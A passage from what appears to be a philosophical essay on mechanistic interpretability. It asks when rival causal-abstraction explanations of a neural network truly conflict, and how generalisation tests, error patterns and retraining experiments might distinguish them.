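| M, with b1 stored in d1 and b2 in d2; M*, at the same two units | Yes: if all four inputs are 1, forcing d1 to 0 should change the answer according to M but not M* |
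| p is stored in the unit that B uses for q; that unit holds q | Yes: with (1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 1) as the source, A predicts 0 and B predicts 1 |

By this test, many apparent rivals are compatible, and whether two algorithms conflict can depend on the choice of sites. The test is more lenient than Méloux and colleagues' definition, which counts a difference in location alone as a conflict. If a network keeps redundant copies of a variable, two accounts that place it at different sites can both be right. They conflict if each includes the claim that its own site is the only one that matters.

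The word "possible" matters because researchers can perform only some interventions. Two explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish (members of one equivalence class, in Joshi and colleagues' terms) may still predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run. Explanations that agree on everything are a different case. Méloux and colleagues compare competing accounts of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. M with its translation and M* also make identical predictions about the two units. A and B don't if they make claims about the same site, because a swap there could show that at least one is wrong.

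### Explanations as tools

A pragmatist would say that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view as one response to their own results. They cite the dispute over the interpretability illusion, in which Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that a direction found by DAS still allowed prediction and control even if it worked through a dormant pathway.

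Geiger and colleagues make a strong case for a version of this view. According to a popular theory of causation, a good explanation describes what would happen if things were different and what one could change to get a different result. The theorem about unrestricted maps guarantees that such changes exist for any suitable algorithm. The changes are also modular, so one can alter the variable for the first equality without altering the variable for the second. The theorem could therefore support causal explanation rather than show that it is trivial, because a network that performs a task can always be controlled through the variables of an algorithm for that task.

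But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can find or use it. Geiger and colleagues concede that the necessary changes might be too complex to carry out, and that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding some of them. The map itself can also produce control over the tested cases, as it did in the untrained Pythia model, where that control disappeared with new names. A pragmatist could reasonably call that explanation a failure, but only after specifying that control should extend to new names.

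Joshi and colleagues make the same point against what they call pragmatic interpretability, which judges research by measurable progress on practical tasks. They cite cases in which a direction predicted a property well but pushing the activations along it didn't reliably change the behaviour, and others in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set but not under different conditions. They think causal analysis helps to work out when success on one set of cases should carry over to others. Working that out takes more than success on the cases already tested, but it doesn't require the network to have a single real algorithm.

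### New cases

Geiger and colleagues look to generalisation for a way to choose. They are inclined to accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever the algorithm is an abstraction of some translation of the system, which would mean that M* implements M. They also recognise the strong intuition that it doesn't. They find it hard to see what more than such an abstraction anyone could demand if the aim is to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't observed.

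Their example is a child who solves the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses M and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, because the child only has to treat the arrows as new values of a3 and a4. If the child fails, we should conclude that b2 stood for "same expression" at best, not for sameness in general.

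This test is a good way to expose an algorithm that works only on familiar objects, but it doesn't separate M from M*, because both circuits give the right answer once the child has encoded the arrows as a3 and a4. The pattern of mistakes would be more informative. In M, a single step judges the second pair, so a child who wrongly thinks that two new symbols match should get the answer wrong whatever the first pair is. In M*, one step uses all four objects, so the child could learn the right answer for cases where the first pair matches and still get it wrong when the first pair differs.

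The best evidence that variables inside a network can help predict new behaviour comes from Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to forecast mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this kind of predictive success could justify using linear maps. If a map finds variables in the form the network uses, new inputs should set those variables correctly, whereas there is no reason to expect a contrived map to keep working. They add that the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks. On this view, linearity is a hypothesis about how certain networks work that evidence could overturn.

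They also expect successful learners to favour simple, general algorithms, because learning to generalise involves compressing what the learner has seen. That gives some reason to prefer M to a lookup table, but little reason to prefer A to B, since both are short and general.

New training may distinguish A from B better than new inputs would. Geiger and colleagues say that predicting how a system will adapt requires an understanding of how it learns, which abstraction alone doesn't provide. A researcher could train some copies of the logic-puzzle network to answer only whether o1 AND o2 is true, and others to answer only whether o1 OR o3 is true. If the network already computes p but not q, the first group should learn faster. Training untrained networks on the same two questions would show whether one is simply easier to learn. If the first group still had a clear advantage after accounting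 for that, the result would favour A. Equal learning speeds would be inconclusive, because the network might hold the three facts separately and be able to combine them either way.
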